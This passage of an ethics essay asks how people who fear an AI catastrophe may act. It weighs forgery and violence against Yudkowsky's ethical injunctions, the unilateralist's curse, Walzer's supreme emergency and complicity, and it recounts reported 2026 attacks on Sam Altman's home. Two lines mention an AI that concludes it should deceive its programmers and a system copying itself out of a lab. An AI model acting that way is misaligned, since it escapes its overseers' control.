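In Norse myth the gods and their human allies fight the monsters at the end of the world and lose. J. R. R. Tolkien, the novelist and Old English scholar, thought the courage in such stories was the great contribution of early northern literature. In his 1936 lecture on *Beowulf* he quoted the critic W. P. Ker, who had written that the gods are on the right side even though it loses, and that they don't regard their defeat as a refutation.

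The reasoning behind this is sound. If three men beat up a passer-by who tried to protect a stranger from them, the beating doesn't show that he should have walked on. They won because they were stronger, which has no bearing on who was right. For anyone who expects a catastrophe, this removes one bad reason for despair, which is the feeling that a cause must have been foolish if it was going to fail. Some ways of fighting for the cause may still be wrong.

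Tolkien made that point himself in *The Homecoming of Beorhtnoth Beorhthelm's Son* (1953), a verse play and an essay. In 991 a Viking force landed on an island near Maldon in Essex, joined to the shore only by a causeway so narrow that a few men could hold it. According to an Old English poem, they did. The Vikings asked to cross so that there could be a proper battle, and Beorhtnoth, the English commander, agreed. He was killed, and the men of his household fought on around his body until they died too. The poet blames Beorhtnoth's *ofermod*, which Tolkien translated as "overmastering pride".

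Tolkien thought it would have been heroic for Beorhtnoth and his men to fight to the last in order to stop the invaders. But Beorhtnoth treated a desperate defence as a sporting match, and other men died for his gesture. Tolkien admired the old retainer Beorhtwold, who says near the end that will must be harder and heart bolder as strength grows less. Beorhtwold had no say in the decision and asked nobody below him to die for it. The same courage is more dangerous in a commander, who can sacrifice other people's lives as well as his own.

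Some historians have defended Beorhtnoth's decision to let the Vikings cross from the island. If he had kept them there, they could have sailed away and raided a town with no army near it, so this may have been his best chance to destroy them. If that was his reason, he took a terrible risk to protect the people they would have attacked next, and Tolkien misjudged him. But Tolkien's distinction would still hold, because the defence depends on Beorhtnoth having a motive other than pride.

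### Hal Finney at his keyboard

Hal Finney faced defeat by a disease rather than an enemy. Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 1*, a speech for a rationalist winter ceremony, introduces him as one of the programmers behind PGP, which protects the privacy of email. In 2009 he announced on LessWrong that he had ALS, which gradually paralyses the body but normally leaves the mind intact. It usually kills within two to five years by stopping the person's breathing. Finney hoped to keep writing free software after he could no longer move.

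Later that year he gave readers an update, which appears in *Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander. His voice had grown weaker and more slurred over two months, and his right hand had lost strength. He called it "annoying and worrisome" that the disease had begun with his voice and hands, which he used most. By 2013 he was almost completely paralysed, and breathed and ate through tubes. He used an eye tracker to write code meant to help people keep their bitcoin safe, working at what he guessed was a fiftieth of his old speed. He died in 2014, having arranged for a company to preserve his body in the hope that future medicine could revive him.

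Statman's account can't explain what people admire in Finney's conduct, because a disease doesn't treat anybody as an object. The archer is a better comparison. Finney described his decline accurately, including what frightened him, and used his remaining ability for work that helped others. His announcement was for years the highest-rated post on the site, so he did have an audience of a kind. But his readers couldn't see him spend an afternoon on a few lines of code, and the code would have been just as useful under another name.

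### Four tests of honourable failure

These cases suggest that a person who expects to fail acts honourably if she is truthful about her situation, makes a real effort, takes care of those her failure will hurt, and doesn't act for show. These four conditions partly explain the tombstone sense of dignity, in which people can behave well even though they lose. Each condition seems to give the wrong answer in at least one case.

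A father on a sinking ship tells his four-year-old daughter that a boat is coming, though he knows that none is. Nobody would call him dishonourable for this lie, because she can't do anything with the truth except be afraid. Lying to the adults in the next cabin would be different, because they might use their last minutes to look for a raft or write to their children. On the evening before the final deportation from Białystok, the Germans told the head of the Jewish council that they would move the workers and their families to Lublin in the morning. He didn't warn Tenenbaum, whose fighters lost a night they could have used to prepare. Truthfulness in this setting means not fooling oneself or withholding facts from people who have decisions to make.

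Real effort seems the wrong standard for a patient with ALS who refuses the ventilator that Finney accepted. Many refuse it, and some spend their remaining months with their families rather than working. That doesn't make their conduct worse than Finney's. He still had something he wanted to do and could do, whereas they may judge that another year on a machine would give them nothing they value. So the standard should be real effort towards an aim the person has good reason to hold, which needn't be staying alive as long as possible. A campaigner fails this test if she keeps organising marches she knows are useless to avoid feeling guilty at home.

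An aggressor can exploit resisters' concern for the people who would suffer reprisals. The Germans punished whole communities for acts of resistance because they knew that fighters would care. If the risk to others always ruled out resistance, anyone willing to take hostages would be safe from it. Concern for others can require fighters to change how they resist without requiring them to surrender. The Kraków group, for example, attacked in a place and manner that made reprisals against the ghetto less likely. Someone who means to risk other people's lives should ask them first if she can. If she can't, she owes them a better reason than the hope of a finer battle, one that she could give to their faces.

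The rule against display allows protest, even though protest is pointless if nobody notices it. Anielewicz was glad that a radio station had reported the fighting, and that is no reason to think less of him. Publicity can bring help, warn other people or leave a true record. The test, as with the councillor who denounced an unjust vote, is whether the person would give up publicity if silence did more good. The fighters in Kraków gave up recognition when they hung a Polish flag. In Tolkien's view, Beorhtnoth let the enemy cross the causeway rather than give up a chance of glory.

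Someone can pass all four tests and still be fighting for the wrong side. A German officer in Berlin in April 1945 might tell his men honestly that the war is lost, defend his street with skill, get the civilians out of the cellars first, and have no interest in medals. He would have some real virtues, but every day that he and others like him held out would keep the government that built Treblinka in power. Neither defeat nor courage in defeat shows whether a cause is right. Ines therefore has to ask whether the law she is campaigning for would make people safer, which she can't judge by how bravely or honestly she campaigns.

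## What desperation does not permit

The Germans were already murdering the Jews of Warsaw when the ghetto fighters opened fire. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe has only a forecast, and most of the people she might hurt have done nothing comparable. She may still be drawn to the argument that normally wrong acts are permissible when everything is at stake and nothing else will help. According to this argument, everyone will die if the catastrophe comes, and letters, research and treaties will almost certainly fail to prevent it, while some drastic act might succeed.

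Suppose Paul, a volunteer on Ines's campaign, wants to forge a memo in which a company's engineers admit they lost control of a system. He hopes newspapers will print it and frightened ministers will pass a law. Nobody would be physically hurt. Ines dislikes the plan, but she can't immediately say why one lie should matter when eight billion lives are at risk.

### What there is left to lose

Paul says they have nothing to lose. But Ines thinks humanity has a 40% chance of surviving, and the forgery could reduce it. Suppose that, leaving aside the risk of exposure, the memo would raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000, which would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that a journalist exposes the forgery, and that ministers would then trust genuine warnings a little less, so that the chance of survival falls from 40% to 39.96%. Exposure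 would mean 3.2 million more deaths in expectation. A one-in-ten chance of exposure therefore means 320,000 more, so the forgery would do four times as much harm as good.

These numbers are invented, and Paul could dispute any of them. But they show that high stakes multiply the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success, so high stakes don't favour drastic acts in particular.

Deeper pessimism supports Paul's plan only if he has a reason to think that forgery would work where honest campaigning wouldn't. If the chance of survival is only 0.1%, losing a thousandth of it means 8,000 expected deaths instead of 3.2 million. But if survival is so unlikely because governments ignore almost every warning, they will probably ignore the forged memo too. If the memo's expected benefit shrinks in the same proportion as humanity's chances, from 80,000 lives to 200, it still does four times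 as much harm as good.

### Gains too small to tell from losses

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Ines, but he rejects the argument from desperation. In his 2022 post on dignity, he wrote that hare-brained schemes of this kind usually do harm, because their inventors answer every objection by saying everyone is doomed otherwise. He also described people who think judging acts by their consequences means doing anything with one good consequence. When they consider robbing a bank to help the poor, they count the money the poor receive but not the damage to everyone's trust in banks. Yudkowsky thinks such people should stop calculating and ask themselves informally whether the plan is decent behaviour.

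The critic who had written that nature grades people on what happens replied that the post assumed no unethical plan would work. He thought people should break a moral rule if doing so improved the chance of success by even one in 100,000. When others asked for examples, he suggested organising AI companies into a cartel, shunning researchers who make AI more capable, halting the supply of computer chips, and setting computing back a few years. These measures would allow more time for a lucky discovery.

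Yudkowsky asked how likely the world was to survive even if such a plan gained it three or six more years. The critic admitted that the chances were low. Yudkowsky then asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and have almost everyone die anyway. He advised the critic to step back and not to damage the reputations of people who were still gathering resources and watching for a miracle.

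That question is a little unfair to the critic, since a three-year delay would be worth a great deal even if everyone died afterwards. Some of his proposals also needn't break any serious moral rule. For example, governments could limit the supply of chips openly and by law, as they do with uranium.

Yudkowsky's better reply is that people who think they have found a tiny gain are often wrong about whether it is a gain at all. The critic said he couldn't reliably estimate probabilities below 1%, yet he was willing to break moral rules for an improvement a thousand times smaller than 1%.

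Another participant suspected that people who appeal to unforeseen harms are often just uncomfortable about breaking rules, and noted that it is easy to stop looking for further effects once you have reached the conclusion you wanted. This is a fair warning, since unforeseen effects can be good. Paul's forgery might embolden a real engineer to come forward with a true story. But Paul has probably thought of a dozen plans and kept the one that looked best to him, and choosing this way favors plans he has overrated. He also wants to feel that he is doing something. For both reasons, he is more likely to overestimate the plan than to underestimate it.

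### Rules to keep when the sums favour breaking them

Yudkowsky had worked out the reasoning behind this in essays from 2008. He used *ethical injunction* to mean a rule that you keep even when you believe that breaking it would do more good. Refusing to do what you believe is best can make sense because the rule is meant for occasions when that belief is likely to be wrong.

The problem resembles testing for a rare disease. Suppose that killing an innocent person would save the world in one out of every 10,000 situations in which somebody considers it, and that people judge such situations correctly 99% of the time. Out of a million situations, they would recognise 99 of the 100 genuine ones, but would also be wrongly convinced that they should kill in about 10,000 others. About 99% of the people who felt sure would be mistaken, even though their judgement was excellent by ordinary standards.

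Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect mistakes of this kind. The first is that humans run on what he calls corrupted hardware. People easily persuade themselves that what gives them money, power or importance is also best for everyone, so someone who decides to rob banks for the greater good has probably deceived herself. The second is that some acts usually turn out fine but occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the person never considered. Lying is an example, because the liar has to protect each lie from every fact that might expose it. Someone who has got away with two lies may take this as evidence that a third is safe.

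Yudkowsky argued that adding these dangers to the calculation does not make its recommendation trustworthy, because the same unreliable mind does the revised calculation. He compared a person in this position to an AI under development that concludes it should deceive its programmers. They would want it to shut down at that point rather than check whether this particular deception was justified. He also observed that people who believe they have outgrown their ethics always seem to want looser rules. If they were correcting for their own bias, some should have decided their rules were too lax.

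A reader of the 2008 essay asked which rules deserve this protection. A child in a dictatorship may learn never to question the leader, and a believer never to doubt a doctrine, and both may be told they aren't clever enough to judge for themselves. An injunction is easier to trust if it keeps the person who holds it from harming others and if people with very different interests accept it. A rule against killing bystanders meets both conditions, while a rule against questioning the leader mainly protects the leader.

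Yudkowsky didn't claim that injunctions hold in every possible case. His example was the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid, who planted a bomb on a ferry in 1944 to stop heavy water from reaching Germany's atomic research programme. A watchman found the saboteurs, believed they were hiding from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid shook his hand and didn't warn him. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thought Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he couldn't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs.

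Haukelid's case also differs from Paul's. The saboteurs were fighting an invader in a declared war, had approval from London, and knew that sinking the ferry would destroy the cargo. Paul has no authority beyond his own conviction, and his plan depends on a long chain of guesses about how journalists and ministers will react.

Yudkowsky's position still rests on a prediction that no extreme act would really save the world. He has written that he will probably "play nice" for that reason, but he did not promise to do so whatever happened. People who think killing the innocent is wrong in itself have a firmer reason for restraint, because it doesn't depend on whether the killing would work.

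### Twenty people and one bad idea

Even if Paul is usually a good judge, other people may also have thought of forging a memo. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want only the common good, but they disagree about whether the step would help. If each follows her own judgement, the step happens as soon as one member favours it, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

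Suppose forging the memo would be harmful, and each of 20 volunteers who could forge it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one forges the memo is about 64%. With 100 volunteers, it is over 99%. In general, if *N* people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

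Nobody in this example is selfish or stupid, and the volunteers aren't biased towards forgery, since each rejects it 19 times out of 20. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done it earlier but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The curse applies to the companies as much as to their opponents. If any one of six companies could release a dangerous system, the one most confident that the system is safe will release it first. A person who finds that reckless can't consistently use her own unusual confidence to justify a drastic step.

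The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for people to share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. Paul could show his plan to Ines and the other volunteers, who might see a flaw in it. But sharing can be dangerous, for example when scientists discover how to make a virus deadlier. People with the same facts also sometimes still disagree.

A second remedy doesn't require the group to talk to each other. Each person asks what she should believe if her opinion were the most favourable in the group, since that is when her decision matters. She should then act only if the benefit looks well above zero, and she should be more cautious the more people could have acted and haven't. In one version of their model, a person in a pair should require an estimated benefit about half the size of the typical error in such estimates, and a person in a group of four should require one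 about as large as that error.

Finally, people can leave the decision to the group while keeping their own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law or custom, or take a vote. If the 20 volunteers voted, and their errors were independent, the chance that a majority wrongly chose forgery would be less than one in a billion. If a group can't vote, each member can imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists made a more formal group decision in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers. They agreed on guidelines at a conference the next year.

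The arithmetic holds only if people make their mistakes independently, and volunteers on the same campaign probably don't. If all 20 got their beliefs from the same website, they would all be right or all be wrong. The chance that somebody forged the memo would then be 5% instead of 64%, but a vote would give no protection, because they would all vote the same way. Paul should therefore ask people who don't share his assumptions. Bostrom and colleagues also consider extending the vote to everyone the act would affect, which in this case is everyone alive.

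Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might have done harm in the past, because mavericks and dissidents have brought about a lot of progress that their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked a secret American study of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to it would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from this admission that independent action has been good on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that independent action may have helped mainly because earlier societies were too deferential.

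Ellsberg's case does little to support Paul's plan. Ellsberg released true documents, so millions of people could judge the war for themselves and decide he was wrong. Paul wants to choose the law himself and give everyone else false reasons for supporting it. A group is better able to correct a mistake when others can examine and reverse what was done, and it cannot correct a killing.

### Attacks and threats linked to fear of AI

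Some people have been accused of going much further than forgery. *Wired* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence.

The most serious documented attack came on 10 April 2026. Before dawn, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home, according to Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2026). Altman was at home, but the fire went out and nobody was hurt. The man then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill the people inside. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with offences including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard.

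The Justice Department said the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home was carrying a document that called for crimes against AI executives and investors. One section was about "our impending extinction", Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*. These are still allegations. At a court hearing on 8 July, the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the accused's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A frightening forecast may therefore be only part of the explanation, even if the prosecutors are right about what he did.

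Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to shoot at the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Thubron, in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, reports no motive for the shooting, so it shouldn't count as violence over AI.

Altman responded to the fire by publishing a photograph of his family, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, two organisations that campaign against the race to build more powerful AI, condemned the violence. The accused had been active on a PauseAI online forum two years earlier. That doesn't make the organisation responsible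 for what he allegedly did later, but its members had to spend their time explaining that they opposed murder rather than why they wanted a pause.

Critics accused Yudkowsky of encouraging violence in 2023, after he argued in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce an international ban. People can reasonably think this proposal reckless, since it might start a war. But he was proposing that states enforce a policy they have announced and debated, and that doesn't permit a private person to use a petrol bomb. All law ultimately depends on force, and wanting the police to arrest fraudsters doesn't mean wanting neighbours to beat them up.

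Peaceful protest is different, because marching outside a company's offices or calling its chief executive reckless threatens nobody. Fear of AI, like fear of nuclear power, is not a crime. Blaming every strongly worded warning for the attack would leave no lawful way to say that a technology might kill everyone. People who issue such warnings can still take care to say what does and doesn't follow from them.

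### What such acts do to a cause

Violence would be a bad way to stop AI even if nobody cared about the victims. Several companies in more than one country are building it, and each has deputies, investors and copies of its work. Killing one executive would not remove the money or the rivalry that drives the work. The people still building it would have good reason to hide their research, hire guards, and treat outside critics as a danger.

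The closest evidence comes from other movements. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. It reported that 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Movements may turn to violence because they face harsher governments, which would explain part of the gap. In a 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s, Omar Wasow found that white voters near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent protests moved towards the Republicans. He used rainfall, which affects whether people riot but not how they would otherwise vote, to test whether violence caused the shift towards the Republicans, and found that it probably did.

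Some experiments point the other way. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that people who read about an activist group with radical tactics became more favourable to a moderate group in the same movement. But the participants were judging descriptions of activists, and the researchers didn't measure whether the movement got the policy it wanted. A reputation for violence would be particularly damaging to a cause that needs rival governments to sign a treaty and trust each other to keep it.

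Lies damage trust less visibly. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if good people lie whenever the stakes seem high enough, nobody, including other good people, can learn anything from what good people say. Suppose that a year after Paul's forgery, a real engineer loses control of a system and writes a memo about it. Journalists who printed the forgery will hesitate to print the new memo, and the company will say that campaigners have faked memos before. Paul would have made it harder to act on the warning Ines has been hoping for. Even if nobody exposed him, Ines would know that he lies when he thinks it matters, and she could never again rely on what he told her about the campaign.

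### Supreme emergency

These are reasons to doubt that breaking the rules would work, but they leave open what a person should do if it would. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer made the most serious case that moral limits can be overridden. He believes that deliberately killing civilians violates their rights, and that a government can't normally justify it by pointing to the benefits. Yet he thinks Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War.

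Britain was then in what Walzer calls a *supreme emergency*. To justify bombing the cities, the danger had to be imminent and morally unthinkable, and the bombing had to be the only hope of averting defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on terrorism quotes his description of Nazism as "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives". *Even Dirtier Hands in War* gives slightly different conditions. The state must be the victim of aggression and about to lose the war, and defeat must bring extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights. The justification lapsed when Germany could no longer expect to win, but the Allies kept bombing. The whole campaign killed about 600,000 civilians.

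Walzer thinks that leaders who order the killing in such an emergency do something gravely wrong that they nevertheless ought to do, a predicament known as dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes two ways of rejecting this apparent contradiction. The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks that a leader who chooses the lesser evil has done right, and may feel guilty without being guilty. Absolutists hold that nobody may intentionally kill the innocent, even to prevent a catastrophe, so the leader should have refused.

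Whichever of them is right about the logic, Walzer's version has a practical advantage over Nielsen's. A leader who believes that each raid is a terrible wrong has a reason to keep looking for an alternative, which a leader who thinks he has merely calculated correctly may lack.

Walzer was once more willing to allow exceptions. In a 1973 article he discussed a politician who orders the torture of a suspect to prevent bombings, and another who buys an election with a corrupt contract. He later restricted dirty hands to cases in which the survival of a whole community is at stake. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (2011), Igor Primoratz calls Walzer's account vague and proposes a stricter one. For Primoratz, a state's loss of independence is a political disaster, but only something like the extermination or expulsion of an entire people is a moral disaster that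 might justify attacks on civilians. Even then, there must be very good grounds for thinking that the attacks will work and that nothing else will. Primoratz suspects that there may never have been a case that met these conditions.

The two also disagree about how sure a leader must be. Walzer says that in an extreme emergency people must wager the crime against the evil that awaits them: "There is no option; the risk otherwise is too great." The reply is that Walzer weighs the size of the threat but not of the crime. A government that is going to burn families in their homes needs better evidence than it would for an ordinary gamble, because the families will certainly die and the benefit may never come.

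Other critics ask who may use the exemption. C. A. J. Coady wondered why, if states may attack civilians in a supreme emergency, stateless armed groups may not. *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, applies Coady's question to suicide bombers who believe their nation's survival is at stake. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could use the exemption too. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if such emergencies exist, every situation that justifies war must be one, which would turn a rare exception into a normal condition of war. Lund (2011) defends Walzer in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* and thinks his limits are tight enough to keep the exemption narrow.

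### Whether a forecast of doom could qualify

Human extinction would be worse than any defeat Walzer discusses, so a forecast of it easily meets his condition about the size of the evil, but it meets his other conditions much less well. British leaders could see that France had fallen and that German bombers were over London, and so could anyone who disagreed with them about strategy. The forecast about AI rests on an argument about systems that nobody has built yet, and AI researchers' estimates of the danger run from almost zero to near certainty. Ines may be right about the 60%, but a person she harmed could reasonably ask why her estimate should justify harming him.

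Judging when an emergency begins and ends is hard even with good evidence. The two encyclopedia entries, written with the whole history of the war available, date Walzer's exemption differently. One ends it around the close of 1941, while the other still places Britain in an emergency early in 1942. The difference matters because the exemption covers the bombing of German civilians. A person who expects disaster at some unknown time in the next twenty years has no comparable evidence for judging whether the emergency has started.

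She would also have to show that the drastic act will probably work and that nothing else will, and a forecast that supports one claim tends to weaken the other. If she thinks humanity has a fair chance because governments may still act, lawful means aren't exhausted. If she thinks the chance is nearly zero because several companies will race ahead whatever anyone does, attacking one of them won't prevent the catastrophe. Both claims can be true only if a single act would stop every dangerous project when nothing lawful could. Nobody has described such an act, and a private person who believed she had found one should remember that other people have been just as sure and were wrong.

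Walzer had political and military leaders in mind. A cabinet has advisers who can contradict it and a parliament that can remove it, and its members act for a public that expects their protection. These safeguards often fail, but a person who decides alone has none of them. Coady's question shows that states can't be the only possible claimants, since a stateless people facing massacre would have at least as good a case. But that case doesn't extend to someone who appoints herself defender of all humanity, when most people have never heard of her and might object to her methods.

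Waldron's question about enemies is the most awkward for anyone who wants to use the exemption against AI companies. Wei Dai, complaining about heroic responsibility, pointed out that the companies also say or think they are trying to save the world. If the stakes free a saboteur from ordinary limits, they also free the head of a company, who can then lie to regulators or skip safety tests with a clear conscience. Everyone in the dispute is safer if nobody can claim an exemption based on their own forecast.

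A person may still break some rules in an emergency. Suppose a night technician sees a system copying itself out of a laboratory, can't reach her manager, and smashes a locked glass panel to cut the power. She damages company property, but she does it to stop something happening in front of her. She harms no bystander, she can explain herself in the morning, and the company can replace the glass if she was wrong. Most moral theories would allow this without any doctrine of supreme emergency.

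Paul's plan has none of these features, so Ines should refuse to help with it and tell the other volunteers why. If he starts talking about arson instead of forgery, she should also tell the police.

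## Joining, staying, refusing and speaking out

Ines could turn Paul down without giving anything up. Refusing is harder when the offer is a legal, decently paid job at an institution that may be helping to cause the catastrophe. In *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a man offered a job of this kind.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist without those scruples, who will probably push the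 research harder.

### If not me, someone worse

The older man's argument has three premises:

1. If George refuses, somebody else will do the job.
2. That person will do more harm in it than George would.
3. A person should do whatever leads to the least harm.

It follows that George should take the job. Williams stipulates that the first two premises are true, but someone with a real offer has to find out whether they are.

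Suppose the keen chemist would bring a new nerve gas forward by ten months, and George, working slowly, by four. If George takes the job and the keen chemist finds no other weapons work, the gas arrives six months later than if George had refused. But if a second weapons laboratory hires the keen chemist for a post it would otherwise have left empty, the two men together bring the gas forward by fourteen months, four more than if George had refused.

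Employers also tend to offer a job to the best applicant first, so whoever takes it after a refusal is usually a little worse at it. That is a reason to refuse if the job is to make a dangerous system more powerful, but to accept if the job is to look for dangers.

The argument also works for almost anyone, even the keen chemist if he knows of someone keener. If twenty chemists dislike nerve gas and each takes a job to keep out somebody worse, the laboratory will still have the staff it needs.

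### What integrity adds

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, will tell George to accept if the premises are true, and will think the answer obvious. Williams expected many people to doubt that this answer was even correct. He thought utilitarianism left out each person's special responsibility for what they do, rather than for what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates two complaints about utilitarianism. One is that it holds people responsible for too much, including what others do. Harry's speech to Hermione about heroic responsibility is an extreme version of that view of responsibility. The other complaint is that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity.

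Integrity here includes keeping the commitments a person has built part of his life around, as well as being honest. For George, one of these is opposing chemical weapons. If he must give that up because a stranger is eager to make nerve gas, then how he spends his working life depends on what the stranger wants to do. A man who would leave his wife as soon as he met someone slightly more suitable was never committed to her, and a utilitarian seems similarly ready to drop any commitment for a slightly better option. Nikhil Venkatesh, who defends utilitarianism in a doctoral thesis, notes that philosophers have interpreted this objection in many ways.

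Utilitarians can reply that George is being squeamish, and is protecting his feelings while the laboratory makes more gas. Williams answered that they are only inviting George to look at his feelings from a utilitarian point of view, which is the view in dispute. Other utilitarians look for side effects that would let George refuse, such as the misery he would feel in the job. Williams thought this didn't help them, because if taking the job is right, George's guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little or nothing. His refusal wouldn't set much of an example either, since few people would hear of it and most of them would already have made up their minds.

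A better reply starts from the reason for George's commitment. Presumably he opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people's lungs. If he cares about those people, and his taking the job really would mean less gas, his own commitment seems to require him to take it. He can resist this conclusion only if he is committed to not making such weapons himself, as well as to there being fewer of them. Most people have commitments of both kinds. A woman who hates cruelty may refuse to torture a prisoner even if her refusal means a crueller guard will do it.

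Integrity therefore gives George a good reason to refuse, but that reason gets weaker the more people his presence would protect. If he could steer the whole laboratory from nerve gas to antidotes, his refusal would start to look like the concern for personal moral purity that critics see in some protesters.

### Taking part when one's share changes nothing

Williams's argument is about George's own life, while Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, gave a reason for refusing that has more to do with the victims. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when thousands of airmen in hundreds of aircraft set the city on fire. The city would have burned just the same without any one of them. If people were answerable only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would have been answerable.

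Kutz rejects that standard. On his account, a person is accountable for the harm a group does together if she means to do her share of what the group is doing, regardless of how much difference her share makes. A navigator who guided his bomber to Dresden meant to do his share of the raid, so a survivor could hold him to account for the fire, even though the air force had other navigators who could have replaced him.

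A serious objection to Kutz's principle is that it makes a crew whose bombs all fell in the river as accountable for the burned city as the other crews, because they meant to do their share. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in 2007 that nobody can take part in another person's wrong without causally contributing to it. On his view, the crew deserve blame for trying to help destroy Dresden, but they didn't take part in the burning.

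Gardner's view helps George less than it seems to, because a contribution can be causal without being decisive. Each of Parfit's volunteers helped fill the cart, though nobody would have noticed a missing pint. Kutz and Gardner would usually agree about people who work for an organisation, because most of them contribute something to what it does. They would disagree about an employee whose work the organisation threw away.

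Both accounts apply only if the joint act is wrong, and people disagree about whether building advanced AI is wrong. An engineer who thinks the danger is tiny and the benefits are large may see nothing wrong with it, but one who thinks her company is imposing a 10% chance of death on eight billion people, almost none of whom agreed to it, will find it hard to agree. She is then in the navigator's position, and can't excuse herself by saying the company would have hired someone else.

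It is less clear what follows for people who join to make the work safer. A doctor who treats injured prisoners in a brutal prison helps the prison to run, but she takes no part in the beatings. She does take part if she examines prisoners and certifies them fit for another beating. Someone who tests AI systems for dangers resembles the doctor treating injuries if the company fixes what she finds, and the doctor certifying prisoners if it uses her report to justify a release she thinks is reckless.

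### Saunders and the Manhattan Project

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams that prepared for systems smarter than their makers. In 2024, after resigning, he asked in *Principles for the AGI Race* what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly most things a person can.) He suspects he would have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting an atomic bomb first, and would then have followed the news from Hiroshima with horror, knowing he had a small share of the responsibility.

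He would like to think he would have followed Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who resigned once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. Or he might have signed Leo Szilárd's petition, which asked President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender and a chance to answer before using the bomb. The project carried on without Rotblat, and the petition never reached Truman. The general in charge of the project responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. Still, Rotblat was no longer taking part, which matters on Kutz's account, and he spent much of the next fifty years campaigning against nuclear weapons.

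Saunders doesn't trust people in such a position to choose whichever act they think will have the best consequences, because the scientists who built the bomb had plausible arguments of that sort. He prefers rules that would still limit the damage if the person following them turned out to be wrong. He proposes eight:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority for a decision that the circumstances allow.
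2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate information about the race.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for your opponent to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt alternatives to racing.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

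Saunders uses "racing" to mean doing something that would otherwise be bad because the world is better off if you win than if someone else does. This is the older chemist's argument applied to a company, and Wei Dai complained that heroic responsibility encourages it. The fourth rule tests one of its premises. The Manhattan Project was racing Germany, and Saunders thinks the Americans might have found out sooner that Germany wasn't close to building a bomb.

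The second rule is the strictest. Saunders would not accept benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms, though ten times might be enough if independent reviewers had checked the case. Some of the atomic bomb's designers had worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Saunders thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would probably have been too high. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave an estimate of more than 10% for AI, which is over a hundred times higher. A company that followed the rule might have to stop while less careful rivals carried on. Saunders accepts such drawbacks because a company can recover from waiting too long, unlike extinction.

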